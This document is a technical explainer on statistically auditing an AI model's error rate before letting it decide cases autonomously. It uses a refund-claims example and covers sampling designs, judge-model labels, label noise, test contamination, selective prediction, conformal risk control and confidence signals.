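The refund model gets 2% of claims wrong, so an audit of 400 claims would probably fail it, even though letting it decide claims autonomously would save money. If each careful label costs $20, a larger audit of 1,600 claims would cost $32,000. Autonomy would save $2 per claim, so it would cover the cost of that audit after 16,000 claims.

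Many evaluations use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. This interval is unreliable when there are few errors. After 50 claims with no errors, it runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the model was certain never to make one. With seven errors in 400, its upper limit is 2.8%, so the shop would pass a model that the exact bound rejects. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. On the small ones, only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, a corrected form of the bell-curve method, contained the true rate as often as they should. The exact bound is sometimes looser than necessary, but it holds at least as often as its stated confidence level.

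These guarantees require the shop to fix the sample size before it starts. If it keeps adding claims until the bound falls below 3%, it gives a bad model many chances to pass. Trying several versions of a model causes the same problem. If ten versions each err on 3% of claims and are audited separately, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The claims also need to be independent. Fifty claims built on variants of one forged photograph amount to little more than one test of whether the model can recognise the forgery.

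### Rare errors with severe consequences

The shop may want a limit far below 3% for an irreversible error. Suppose the model occasionally refunds a customer's whole order history instead of one item, and the shop can tolerate this once in 10,000 claims. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the shop needs about 30,000 claims without the error, which would cost $600,000 to label. An audit of 400 claims would be almost useless, because a model that made the error once in 10,000 claims would have a 96% chance of not making it during the audit.

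*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. Traffic in the United States was killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

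By then the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times. More testing of the same kind also can't solve the problem for a deployed AI model if its developer updates it every few months. The organisation has to limit the damage by other means, such as a cap on each refund, or find a way to make the rare error appear more often in tests. To provoke rare failures, engineers run physical products hotter or faster than normal. Pan and colleagues recommend an equivalent for AI, using deliberately corrupted or hostile inputs. These tests show how a system fails, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often such inputs occur in use.

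### Sampling where errors are likely

An audit can save labels by looking harder in some places than others. In *stratified sampling*, the shop divides its claims into groups, audits each separately, and combines the results according to each group's share of the stream:

*ê* = Σ *W*ₛ *ê*ₛ, with variance Σ *W*ₛ² *e*ₛ(1 − *e*ₛ)/*n*ₛ,

where *W*ₛ is the share of claims in group *s*, *e*ₛ its true error rate, *ê*ₛ the rate observed and *n*ₛ the number of labels it receives. The variance is smallest when *n*ₛ is proportional to *W*ₛ√(*e*ₛ(1 − *e*ₛ)), so common groups and error-prone groups both deserve more labels.

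The refund model gets 0.5% of clothing claims and 15.5% of ceramics claims wrong. With 400 labels, the shop can estimate the overall error rate most precisely by using about 255 on clothing and 145 on ceramics, even though ceramics are only a tenth of claims. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 790 claims drawn at random. The shop wouldn't know the two error rates beforehand, but it could estimate them from a small pilot well enough to get most of the benefit.

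The separate results are also more useful for deciding which claims to check. One error among the 255 clothing claims would put that group's error rate below 1.9%, low enough for the shop to stop checking clothing and check only ceramics, which was the cheapest policy in the earlier calculation. If the shop plans to let the model decide without checks only when it is confident, a similar audit can cover just those claims.

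*Importance sampling* extends the idea to individual cases. The shop draws claim *x* with probability *q*(*x*) in place of its natural frequency *p*(*x*), then corrects for the distortion by weighting:

*ê* = (1/*n*) Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] *z*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is 1 if the model erred on claim *i* and 0 otherwise. A claim drawn at ten times its natural frequency counts as a tenth of a claim. The estimate is right on average as long as every claim that could contain an error has some chance of selection.

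Oversampling the claims where an error is possible can greatly reduce the number to audit when errors are rare. Suppose the model can wrongly refund a whole order history only when a customer mentions several orders, which happens in one claim in 100. Auditing about 300 of these claims and finding no errors would put their error rate below 1%, and the rate across all claims below 1 in 10,000. Random sampling would take 30,000 claims to show the same. But this relies on the assumption that the error can't happen in other claims. If the shop also audits 300 ordinary claims and finds no errors, it has shown only that their error rate is below 1%, a limit 100 times higher than 1 in 10,000. Badly chosen sampling weights can also make the estimate erratic, because an error found in a claim drawn at a hundredth of its natural frequency counts as 100 errors.

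### Many machine labels and a few human ones

A second model, or *judge*, can mark the first model's decisions as right or wrong for a fraction of the cost of an employee. Its marks contain errors of their own, but a small number of human labels can correct them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate a rate by

*ê* = (1/*N*) Σ *ŷ*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ (*ŷ*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ).

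Here *ŷ* is 1 if the judge marks a decision as an error, and *y* is 1 if a person does. The first average covers *N* claims that only the judge has checked. The second covers *n* claims that both have checked, and measures how far the judge overcounts. Suppose the judge flags 2.6% of 20,000 claims. On another 400, it flags ten and people find eight errors, so it overcounts by half a percentage point and the corrected estimate is 2.1%.

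Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the human labels remove its average error. The judge's quality affects only the precision. The variance is

Var(*ŷ* − *y*)/*n* + Var(*ŷ*)/*N*,

compared with Var(*y*)/*n* for human labels alone. With many machine labels the second term is tiny, so the method helps when the judge's mistakes vary less than the errors it is counting.

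Since errors are rare, the judge has to be very good. Suppose the refund model errs on 2% of claims, and the judge catches 80% of those errors and wrongly flags 1% of right decisions. With 20,000 machine labels, 400 human labels are then as informative as about 550. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of right decisions, they are worth only about 150, and the shop would do better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number *λ* chosen to minimise the variance:

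*ê* = (1/*n*) Σ *y*ⱼ + *λ*[(1/*N*) Σ *ŷ*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ *ŷ*ⱼ].

The formula reduces to the original at *λ* = 1 and uses only the human labels at *λ* = 0. With the better judge, tuning *λ* raises the effective sample size of the 400 labels to about 765.

Even that gain is less than twofold, although the judge marks 98.6% of decisions correctly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no method of this kind can cut the human labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments on two language-model benchmarks, larger savings were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. A shop that already uses the best model available can't expect to find a better one to judge it.

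Dorner and colleagues also show why a judge's agreement with people is a poor reason to skip human labels. A judge that agrees with people on 98% of claims can still misstate the error rate by two percentage points in either direction, so a true rate of 2% could appear as 0% or 4%, on either side of the shop's threshold.

The usual confidence interval for prediction-powered inference relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when people have found only eight errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide alternatives that avoid it.

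### When the labels are wrong

The calculations so far treat human labels as correct. Suppose the shop's labellers catch 90% of the model's errors but also mark 1% of its right decisions as wrong. A model with a true error rate of 2% then appears to err on 2.8% of claims, and one with a rate of 0.5% appears to err on 1.4%.

If the shop knows how reliable its labellers are, it can reverse the distortion. Let *p* be the share of decisions they mark as errors, *s* the share of real errors they catch and *f* the share of right decisions they wrongly mark. Then

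*e* = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the figures above, (0.0278 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) gives the true 2%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to adjust the threshold instead of the count, so a 3% limit becomes *f* + (*s* − *f*) × 3%, or about 3.7%.

To learn *s* and *f*, the shop needs a smaller set of claims with labels it trusts more, perhaps because three experienced employees agreed on each or because the customer returned the goods. The same formula can correct a machine judge, but Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise for that job in large samples. An estimate of *s* is especially uncertain because it depends on the few cases where the model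 erred, about eight in a random sample of 400 claims. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an algorithm for shortening the confidence interval by dividing the human labels among types of response.

Many auditors recheck only the decisions that the labeller marked as errors. This removes false alarms, as it did for the Dutch word puzzles, but leaves the errors that the labeller missed, so the corrected error rate is too low. Rechecking a random sample of the decisions marked as right would show by how much.

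### Test cases the model has seen before

A model that saw the test cases and their answers in training can repeat the answers without being able to handle new cases. Companies that train language models on much of the public internet will struggle to exclude every published test. Private tests can leak too, for instance when a developer trains on customers' queries.

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks whether anyone can measure a model's error rate without fresh labelled cases. If two models have memorised all the test answers, their test results will be identical, even if one is always right on every other case and the other is always wrong. An evaluator who sees only those results must give both models the same estimated error rate. For at least one of them, that estimate will be wrong by at least half the share of cases that lie outside the test.

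Let *a*ₜ be the share of the stream not covered by its *t* most common inputs. Talwar calls a stream *amenable* if *a*ₜ falls to zero as *t* grows, and proves that evaluation without fresh cases is possible only for amenable streams. A test of *k* cases can be wrong by *a*ₖ/2. For example, if the 10,000 most common inputs cover only a tenth of the stream, a test of 10,000 cases could be wrong by 45 percentage points.

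Contamination does no harm when a stream concentrates on few inputs. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot, which will often be asked "How much is a monthly pass?" The model may have seen the question many times in training, but it still has to answer passengers correctly, so a test that excluded the question would be less realistic. A stream of individual words is also concentrated. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 10,000 distinct words account for nearly 93% of the total.

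For amenable streams, the evaluator records the model's answers on one sample, uses them to score a second, and counts every input that appears only in the second sample as an error. This method needs many labelled cases. If *k* inputs make up nearly all of the stream, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to *k*, whereas a fresh random test needs the same number regardless of how varied the stream is. The increase is unavoidable in the worst case, because a model could make its errors on inputs that are common in use but happened to be scarce in the sample.

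Talwar also gives a version with a valid upper bound for any stream, amenable or not. For the refund shop, that bound would be too high to be of any use. Almost every message and photograph is unique, so nearly every claim in the second sample would count as an error.

Access to new unlabelled cases helps if the right answers follow a known rule. Suppose an evaluator knows that the correct function is additive, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. The evaluator can choose *r* at random, ask the model for the two values on the right, and compare their difference with the model's direct answer for *x*. A model that has only memorised *f*(*x*) is unlikely to pass. Computer scientists call this technique *self-correction*. Talwar proves that it makes evaluation possible for several classes of mathematical function, though the evaluator still needs enough labelled cases to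 identify the right function within the class. The technique can't be used for judgments such as whether a vase arrived cracked, because no comparable rule is known for them.

In practice, the shop can fix this by testing the model on claims that arrived after its developer finished training it. The model wasn't trained on these claims, so the ordinary binomial bound applies. It no longer applies once the shop has used the claims to adjust the model's instructions, or if the developer trains a later version on them.

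### Groups that the average hides

A random audit of 400 claims contains about 40 ceramics claims. Even if the model got all 40 right, the upper bound on its error rate for ceramics would be 7.2%, so the shop could not use this audit to clear ceramics for autonomy as a separate group. To get the bound below 3% for any group, the shop needs at least 99 labelled claims from that group.

Testing more groups requires more labelled cases in each one. If the shop tests 20 product categories separately at 95% confidence, and the model's error rate is 3% in every one, the chance that at least one category passes by luck is about 64%. To hold that chance to 5%, the shop can demand 99.75% confidence for each category, which requires the model to judge 197 claims per category without error, or 3,940 in total. The shop should also define the categories before looking at the results. An auditor who searches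 400 claims for a pattern in the errors will usually find one, and needs a new sample to test whether it is real.

Using machine labels to fill small groups can introduce a new error. Mozer examines the case where a researcher calculates one correction from all the human labels and applies it to every group. If the judge overcounts errors by one percentage point on clothing and undercounts them by four on ceramics, the estimated gap between the two is wrong by five points. More labels don't help, because the single correction cancels out when the groups are compared. Correcting each group separately fixes this, but it requires human labels from every group.

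### Outcomes recorded only for some cases

Old records provide labels only for cases where earlier decisions led someone to record the outcome. If a loan officer rejected an applicant, the bank doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid. If a doctor didn't order a troponin test, the hospital doesn't learn whether the patient's troponin, a sign of heart damage, was high. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. It often occurs with distribution shift, because the records may describe another place or period.

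Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both at once. Their formula for a model's expected error in the new environment is

*ψ* = E_old[ (*p*_new(*x*)/*p*_old(*x*)) × (*D*/*π*(*x*)) × *L* ],

where E_old is an average over the old cases, *D* is 1 if somebody recorded the outcome and 0 if not, *π*(*x*) is the probability of recording it for a case like *x*, and *L* is the model's error on the case. The first factor is an importance weight for the change of environment. The second gives extra weight to kinds of case whose outcomes people seldom recorded.

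Suppose the shop has 20,000 records from an older branch, where half the claims concerned clothing and half ceramics. Employees there inspected the goods to establish the truth in 10% of clothing claims and 50% of ceramics claims. The model gets five of the 1,000 inspected clothing claims wrong and 775 of the 5,000 inspected ceramics claims, a raw error rate of 13%. In the shop's current stream, 90% of claims concern clothing. Each clothing error therefore counts (0.9/0.5)/0.1 = 18 times, and each ceramics error (0.1/0.5)/0.5 = 0.4 times. The total is 90 + 310 = 400 errors in 20,000 claims, so the correct error rate for the current stream is 2%.

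Because the weights can be large and the shop would have to estimate them, Ulichney and Coston train another model to predict the error on each case. They average its predictions over the new environment and use the weighted old cases only to correct those predictions. Small mistakes in the weights and predictions then add little bias, because the remaining bias depends on the product of the two.

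They tested the method on records from American intensive care units, estimating how much error a model trained at one hospital would make at three others with different mixes of patients. In the first experiment, they simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error, and they hid more of the outcomes for older patients. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for the change of patients or only for the missing outcomes could be badly off, although at one hospital the results were too uncertain to show which method had the smallest total error. A second experiment used real laboratory tests. For two of the four conditions, correcting only for missing outcomes gave a much lower estimate of the model's error at some hospitals than correcting for both. Nobody knows which estimate was right, because the untested patients have no results to check against.

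The method depends on four assumptions. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome was recorded must be unrelated to the outcome. Second, cases with the same features must have the same chance of each outcome in both environments. Third, every kind of case must have had some chance of a recorded outcome. Fourth, the old environment must include every kind of case found in the new one. An auditor can use the data to partly test the third assumption, but not the first two. When Ulichney and Coston let a hidden factor influence both the outcome and whether it was recorded, every method they tried became biased, and the bias grew with the strength of the factor.

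For example, employees at the shop might inspect goods when a customer sounds evasive on the telephone, without recording that reason. The inspected claims would then contain more fraud than others that look the same in the records, and no weighting could correct for it. The shop can avoid this problem by choosing some claims at random and inspecting the goods in all of them, regardless of the employees' suspicions or the model's judgment. If it chose 1% of 1,000 claims a day, it would have 400 reliable labels in 40 days.

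## Letting the model decide only the cases it is likely to get right

A model that fails an audit across all claims may still be accurate enough to decide some of them. In *selective prediction*, a model decides some cases and passes the rest to someone else, such as the shop's reviewer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system with two functions. For a case *x*, *f*(*x*) is the model's judgment, and *g*(*x*) is 1 if the model decides the case and 0 if it passes the case on. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the model decides, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases:

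*φ* = E[*g*(*x*)] and *R* = E[*z*(*x*)*g*(*x*)]/*φ*,

where *z*(*x*) is 1 if the judgment is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the model decides 700 of 1,000 claims and gets seven of them wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 1%. In most systems, *g* compares a confidence score with a threshold, so the shop has to choose both.

### Chow's rule

The break-even calculation also works for a single claim, with the claim's difficulty *d*(*m*, *x*) in place of the average error rate. Letting the model decide costs *d*(*m*, *x*)*L* on average, and passing the claim on costs *c* + *rL*. The total is a sum over claims, so the shop minimises it by taking the cheaper option each time. The model should decide when

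*d*(*m*, *x*) < *r* + *c*/*L*.

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published an analysis of the trade-off in 1970. The right-hand side is the break-even error rate, which is still 3% for the refund shop.

Ranking claims by difficulty and letting the model decide the easiest ones also gives the fewest expected errors at any coverage. Suppose the model decides a claim with a 5% chance of error and passes one with a 2% chance to a reviewer. Having it decide the second claim instead of the first leaves coverage unchanged and removes 0.03 expected errors. When no such swap remains, every claim the model decides is at least as easy as every claim it passes to a reviewer. A shop with enough staff for only 200 reviews a day should therefore review the 200 claims on which the model is most likely to err.

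*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this threshold to any set of payoffs. Let *A* be the gain from trusting a right judgment instead of passing it on, and *B* the gain from passing on a wrong judgment instead of trusting it. It is best to trust a judgment when its probability of being right exceeds *B*/(*A* + *B*). At the shop, passing on a claim costs $6 on average, so *A* is $6, *B* is $194 and the threshold is again 97%.

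This threshold works only if the confidence score is calibrated. Subramani and colleagues give the example of a score that is 75% for every right answer and 25% for every wrong one. The score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a user who required 90% confidence would never trust an answer. If the shop instead sets its threshold using labelled claims, only the order of the scores matters.

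### Reading a risk–coverage curve

To draw a *risk–coverage curve*, an evaluator sorts labelled cases from most to least confident and plots the error rate among the first *k* cases for every *k*. Suppose the shop is considering a cheaper model, which gets 30 of 1,000 labelled claims wrong. The table shows four points on its curve. The last column gives the total cost, counting $200 for each error and $6 for each claim the model passes on.

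| Claims the model decides | Errors among them | Selective risk | Error rate among the claims just added | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.4% | $3,400 |
| 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 2.5% | $3,200 |
| 900 | 19 | 2.1% | 6.0% | $4,400 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 11.0% | $6,000 |

The right-hand end of the curve is the error rate under full autonomy. If the confidence score couldn't distinguish correct judgments from incorrect ones, the curve would be roughly flat at 3%. If it distinguished them perfectly, the curve would stay at zero up to 97% coverage. The shop can also use the curve to forecast how much of the environment it can hand over to the model. For example, with a 2% limit on selective risk, this curve suggests almost 90% coverage.

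The shop should hand over fewer than 900 claims if it wants the lowest cost. At 900 claims, the selective risk of 2.1% is below the break-even rate, but the last 200 claims added have an error rate of 6%, and reviewing them would be cheaper. Selective risk is an average that includes all the easy claims, so Chow's rule has to be applied to the last claims added instead.

The same effect appears in Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiment with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Its error rate was 0.9% when it decided 79% of the photographs and 5.7% when it decided 98%. About a quarter of its answers on the additional photographs were therefore wrong.

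The costs in the table are based on a reviewer error rate of 1%, regardless of which claims the model passes on. But claims that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. If the reviewer gets 5% of the passed-on claims wrong, each passed-on claim costs $14 and the break-even rate rises to 7%. The cheapest option in the table is then to let the model decide 900 claims.

### Giving a threshold a guarantee

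The shop drew this curve from a sample, so the true selective risk at a given threshold may be higher than the curve shows. Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that no more than 2% of the model's unreviewed decisions are wrong. If the shop fixed the threshold before looking at the labels, the exact binomial bound applies to the claims above it. With seven errors in 700 claims, the upper bound is about 1.9%, so the threshold meets the requirement.

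If the shop tried ten thresholds and kept the loosest one that passed, it needs a correction like the one for testing many product categories. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves that dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure among the thresholds restores the guarantee, provided the list of thresholds is fixed in advance. Each of the ten then needs 99.5% confidence, which raises the bound for seven errors in 700 to about 2.4%, so that threshold fails. The stricter threshold in the table, with two errors in 500, has a bound of about 1.8% and passes. The correction reduces coverage from 70% to 50%. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the division, so a programmer should follow the theorem instead.

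Dong and Shinnou also offer a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is easier to compute but loose when errors are rare. For seven errors in 700 and a threshold fixed in advance, it gives an upper limit of 5.6% on the error rate, compared with an observed rate of 1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to limit the number of thresholds they test. They start with a threshold in the middle of the sorted list, move to a more generous or stricter one depending on the result, and repeat. With 1,000 labelled cases, this takes only ten tests. Correcting for all 1,000 possible thresholds would raise the bound for seven errors in 700 to about 3.4%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence at almost 60% coverage. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

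The proof assumes that each threshold was chosen without using the labels. A binary search violates this assumption because earlier results determine which threshold it tests next. Testing a list of thresholds fixed in advance avoids this problem.

The shop can also choose the threshold on one sample and test it on a new one, which needs no correction. In the new sample, it has to label only the claims above the threshold. If the true selective risk is 1%, the threshold would pass the 2% limit about 60% of the time with 700 such claims and about 90% of the time with 1,500.

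### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* offers a different kind of guarantee. Let each labelled case have a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the threshold. The method picks the most generous threshold for which

(total loss on the *n* labelled cases + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the limit. Adding 1 to the total treats the next case as if its loss will be as bad as possible. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out, the expected loss on the next case is then at most *α*, under two conditions. The labelled cases and the next one must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and tightening the threshold must never increase the loss on any case.

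Suppose the loss is 1 when the model decides a claim and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. Tightening the threshold then never increases the loss, so the method applies. With 1,000 labelled claims and a 2% limit, the method allows 19 errors, and the model may decide 900 of the claims. The 2% limit applies to all claims, including those the model does not decide, so the error rate among the 900 it decides is slightly higher, at 2.1%.

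Selective risk fails the second condition. If a model decides ten cases and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 10%. A stricter threshold that removes one of the right judgments raises it to about 11%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that the guarantee can fail almost completely for losses that can rise in this way. One remedy is to replace each loss with the largest value it would take at any stricter threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that this keeps the guarantee but can make the threshold far too cautious, because it counts every case at its own worst loss.

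*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves a guarantee for selective risk, the error rate on the cases the model decides. The guarantee depends on stability, meaning how much the loss changes when one labelled case is added or removed. If the loss changes by at most *β* on average, a confidence threshold chosen for a limit of *α* − *β* keeps the error rate within *α*. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated *β* was 0.006. Subtracting this from the error limit raised accuracy from just under 90% to slightly over.

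A correction of 0.6 percentage points is minor for a 10% limit but would use up almost a third of a 2% limit. Angelopoulos also estimates *β* by resampling the labelled cases but has not yet proved that this estimate is reliable.

The conformal guarantee is also weaker because it holds only on average over the samples the shop might have drawn. This matters when the shop is making one decision, since an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit. The binomial method limits the chance of that to 5%.

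### Future cases have to resemble the labelled ones

Both guarantees depend on the labelled cases representing future ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. It used the exact binomial bound to set thresholds for small language models answering school science questions, aiming to keep selective risk at or below 10% with 95% confidence.

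They then instructed one model, Qwen3-4B, to reason before answering. At the old threshold, its selective risk rose from 7% to 20%, twice the limit. A new threshold, set using answers given under the new instructions, brought the risk back down to 7%, but coverage was only 36%, compared with 87% under the original instructions. Because the questions stayed the same, the result supports Pan and colleagues' advice to retest a model after rewriting its instructions.

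Moving to a new kind of question also required new labels. With 25 labelled examples, Salem and colleagues could not certify any threshold for Llama-3.1-8B. With 50, they could let the model answer 28% of questions, and with 500, they could let it answer 70%.

Even without a change, Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of random splits of the data, when the method should have kept that share to 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. Their search over 100 thresholds, which they didn't correct for, probably also contributed. So did measuring the error rate on a few hundred test questions, which would produce some of the excess by chance.

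### Which confidence signal to use

A threshold can guarantee a low error rate with any score, but a poor score leaves few cases above the threshold. The table lists five signals that a deployer can use for single answers. Confidence in a task with many steps is a separate problem.

| Signal | How to obtain it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Record the probability the model gave to each piece of its answer | Access to the probabilities |
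| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | A few more words of output |
| Agreement among samples | Run the model several times and measure how far the answers differ in meaning | Several runs per case |
| Self-verification | Ask the model whether its answer is right and record the probability of "true" | One more short run |
| Internal activations | Train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict errors from the numbers inside the network | Labelled cases and access to the network |

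Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared self-verification with token probability on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). An answer's token probability depends on whether one averages over its tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) or multiplies their probabilities. The table shows the coverage each signal allowed at an error rate of 10% or less.

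| Model and test | Averaged token probability | Total token probability | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.9% | 33.4% | 46.3% |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.4% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.2% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 0.6% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Much of the rise from 0.9% to 46.3% reflects a weak baseline, since total token probability reached 33.4% without a second run. On TruthfulQA, self-verification gave Qwen-7B almost no coverage at this error rate, even though its AUROC improved from 0.593 to 0.667. A score can rank answers better overall and still have errors among its most confident answers, which are the ones that matter for autonomy. Phalod suggests that self-verification may detect a model's shaky reasoning but miss fluent false answers, though the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this.

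Self-verification can also be worse than guessing. TinyLlama, a very small model, had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so its wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones. For another small model, Qwen-1.5B, rewording the verification request changed the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

The comparison with total token probability has a complication. That method sometimes selects a different answer, so it can win by answering better instead of by recognising errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate these two abilities. For a model whose answers stay the same, their formula for selective risk reduces to

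*R* = [*e* − (1 − *φ*)*w*]/*φ*,

where *e* is the error rate on all cases and *w* is the share of passed-on cases that the model would have got wrong. The cheaper refund model has an *e* of 3%, and 23 of the 300 claims it passes on at 70% coverage are errors. The formula gives (0.03 − 0.3 × 0.077)/0.7, or 1%. At a given coverage, the shop can reduce *R* by finding a model that makes fewer errors or a signal that catches more of them. The model was also right on 277 of the 300 claims it passes on, so complacent reviewers are a risk here too.

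Zhang and colleagues tested ways to choose which answers to withhold, using three models and three sets of factual questions. When they used averaged token probability, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When they used agreement among samples, 85% were wrong, about the same as for models trained through reinforcement learning when to say "I don't know". The trained models still had lower error rates when answering the same share of questions, but mainly because training had improved their answers. The share they answered was also hard to adjust. In eight of nine settings, it varied by less than five percentage points across versions trained with different rewards for abstaining.

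On average, training a model only for accuracy and then adding a separate probe gave an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the best abstention training at the same coverage. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially for Llama, while a probe refitted afterwards was less affected. A shop that moves to a more accurate version of its model should therefore redraw the curve, because the old confidence scores may have become less informative.

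Probes also did well in tests by Subramani and colleagues, although their advantage depended on the task. Each signal's score was the quality of the decisions it led to, averaged over all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. For choosing and calling software tools, raw token probability scored 0.53, recalibrated token probability 0.78 and the best probe 0.88. For summaries of scientific papers, the scores were 0.66, 0.77 and 0.78, so recalibration provided almost all the improvement. Salem and colleagues' probe did much worse on science questions, allowing only 5% coverage, against 85% for token probability.

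The 2026 comparisons above did not test stated confidence. Phalod notes that earlier studies found it sensitive to how the user asks for it. The comparisons by Phalod and by Zhang and colleagues used models with at most about eight billion parameters, far weaker than today's leading systems. They therefore support the conclusion that signals fail in different places better than they support any estimate of how much coverage a current model would allow.

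The signal can also come from outside the model. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) break a scientific claim into the conditions it depends on and use a second model to check each one against the evidence. Accuracy differed only modestly across six models, and withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced errors while still leaving a moderate share of questions answered. Their score looks risky for autonomous use because a claim's overall confidence equals that of its most clearly settled critical condition. A claim can therefore score highly even when the evidence leaves its other conditions open.

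A shop that handles refund claims can compare signals by drawing a curve for each one on the same labelled claims. The signal with the best curve may have come out ahead partly by chance, so the shop needs to test it on new claims.

### Groups for which abstention makes things worse

Selective prediction can make a model less accurate on one group even when the overall curve looks good. Suppose the 1,000 labelled claims include 900 for clothing and 100 for ceramics, and the cheaper model gets 15 of each wrong, for error rates of 1.7% and 15%. At the threshold for 70% coverage, it decides 680 clothing claims with two errors and 20 ceramics claims with five. Among the claims it decides, the error rate falls to 0.3% for clothing but rises to 25% for ceramics. The overall rate is 1%, within the shop's 2% limit.

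This can happen when a model relies on a misleading cue. If a sharp photograph of a crack makes the model confident, and fraudsters supply the sharpest photographs, the threshold sends honest claims with blurred pictures to a reviewer and leaves the fraudulent ones to the model. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention could widen accuracy gaps between groups even as it raised average accuracy. Abstention worked well on models that were equally accurate for all groups at full coverage, when the model decides every case. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, notes that accuracy at full coverage strongly indicates how large the gap will become. A deployer can therefore compare the groups' accuracy at full coverage before setting any threshold. Jones and colleagues left open whether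 coverage itself is fair, which matters if customers in one group wait days for a reviewer while others get an instant answer.

Separate thresholds can protect each group, but they reduce coverage. Salem and colleagues divided their science questions into easy, medium and hard groups, set a threshold for each, and split the permitted chance of failure among them. With this method, Qwen3-4B never exceeded the 10% limit in 500 random splits, but its coverage fell from 85% to 48%.

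Group thresholds also help when the mix of cases changes. In another experiment, Salem and colleagues set a single threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then increased the hard ones to half of the test. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials with the single threshold and in none with a threshold for each group. The shift was especially damaging because the groups were based on the model's own confidence. When another model's scores defined the groups, the rates were 31% and 2%.

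### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Breast cancer screening is one of the best-studied settings for this kind of handover. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A 2025 study in *Radiology* by Sarah Verboom and colleagues examined a system in which an AI model decides only when it is confident. The model estimates the probability of cancer in each mammogram and how uncertain that estimate is. According to Healthcare in Europe, when uncertainty is low, a mammogram with a low probability of cancer counts as normal, and one with a high probability means recalling the woman for more tests. Two radiologists read all the others.

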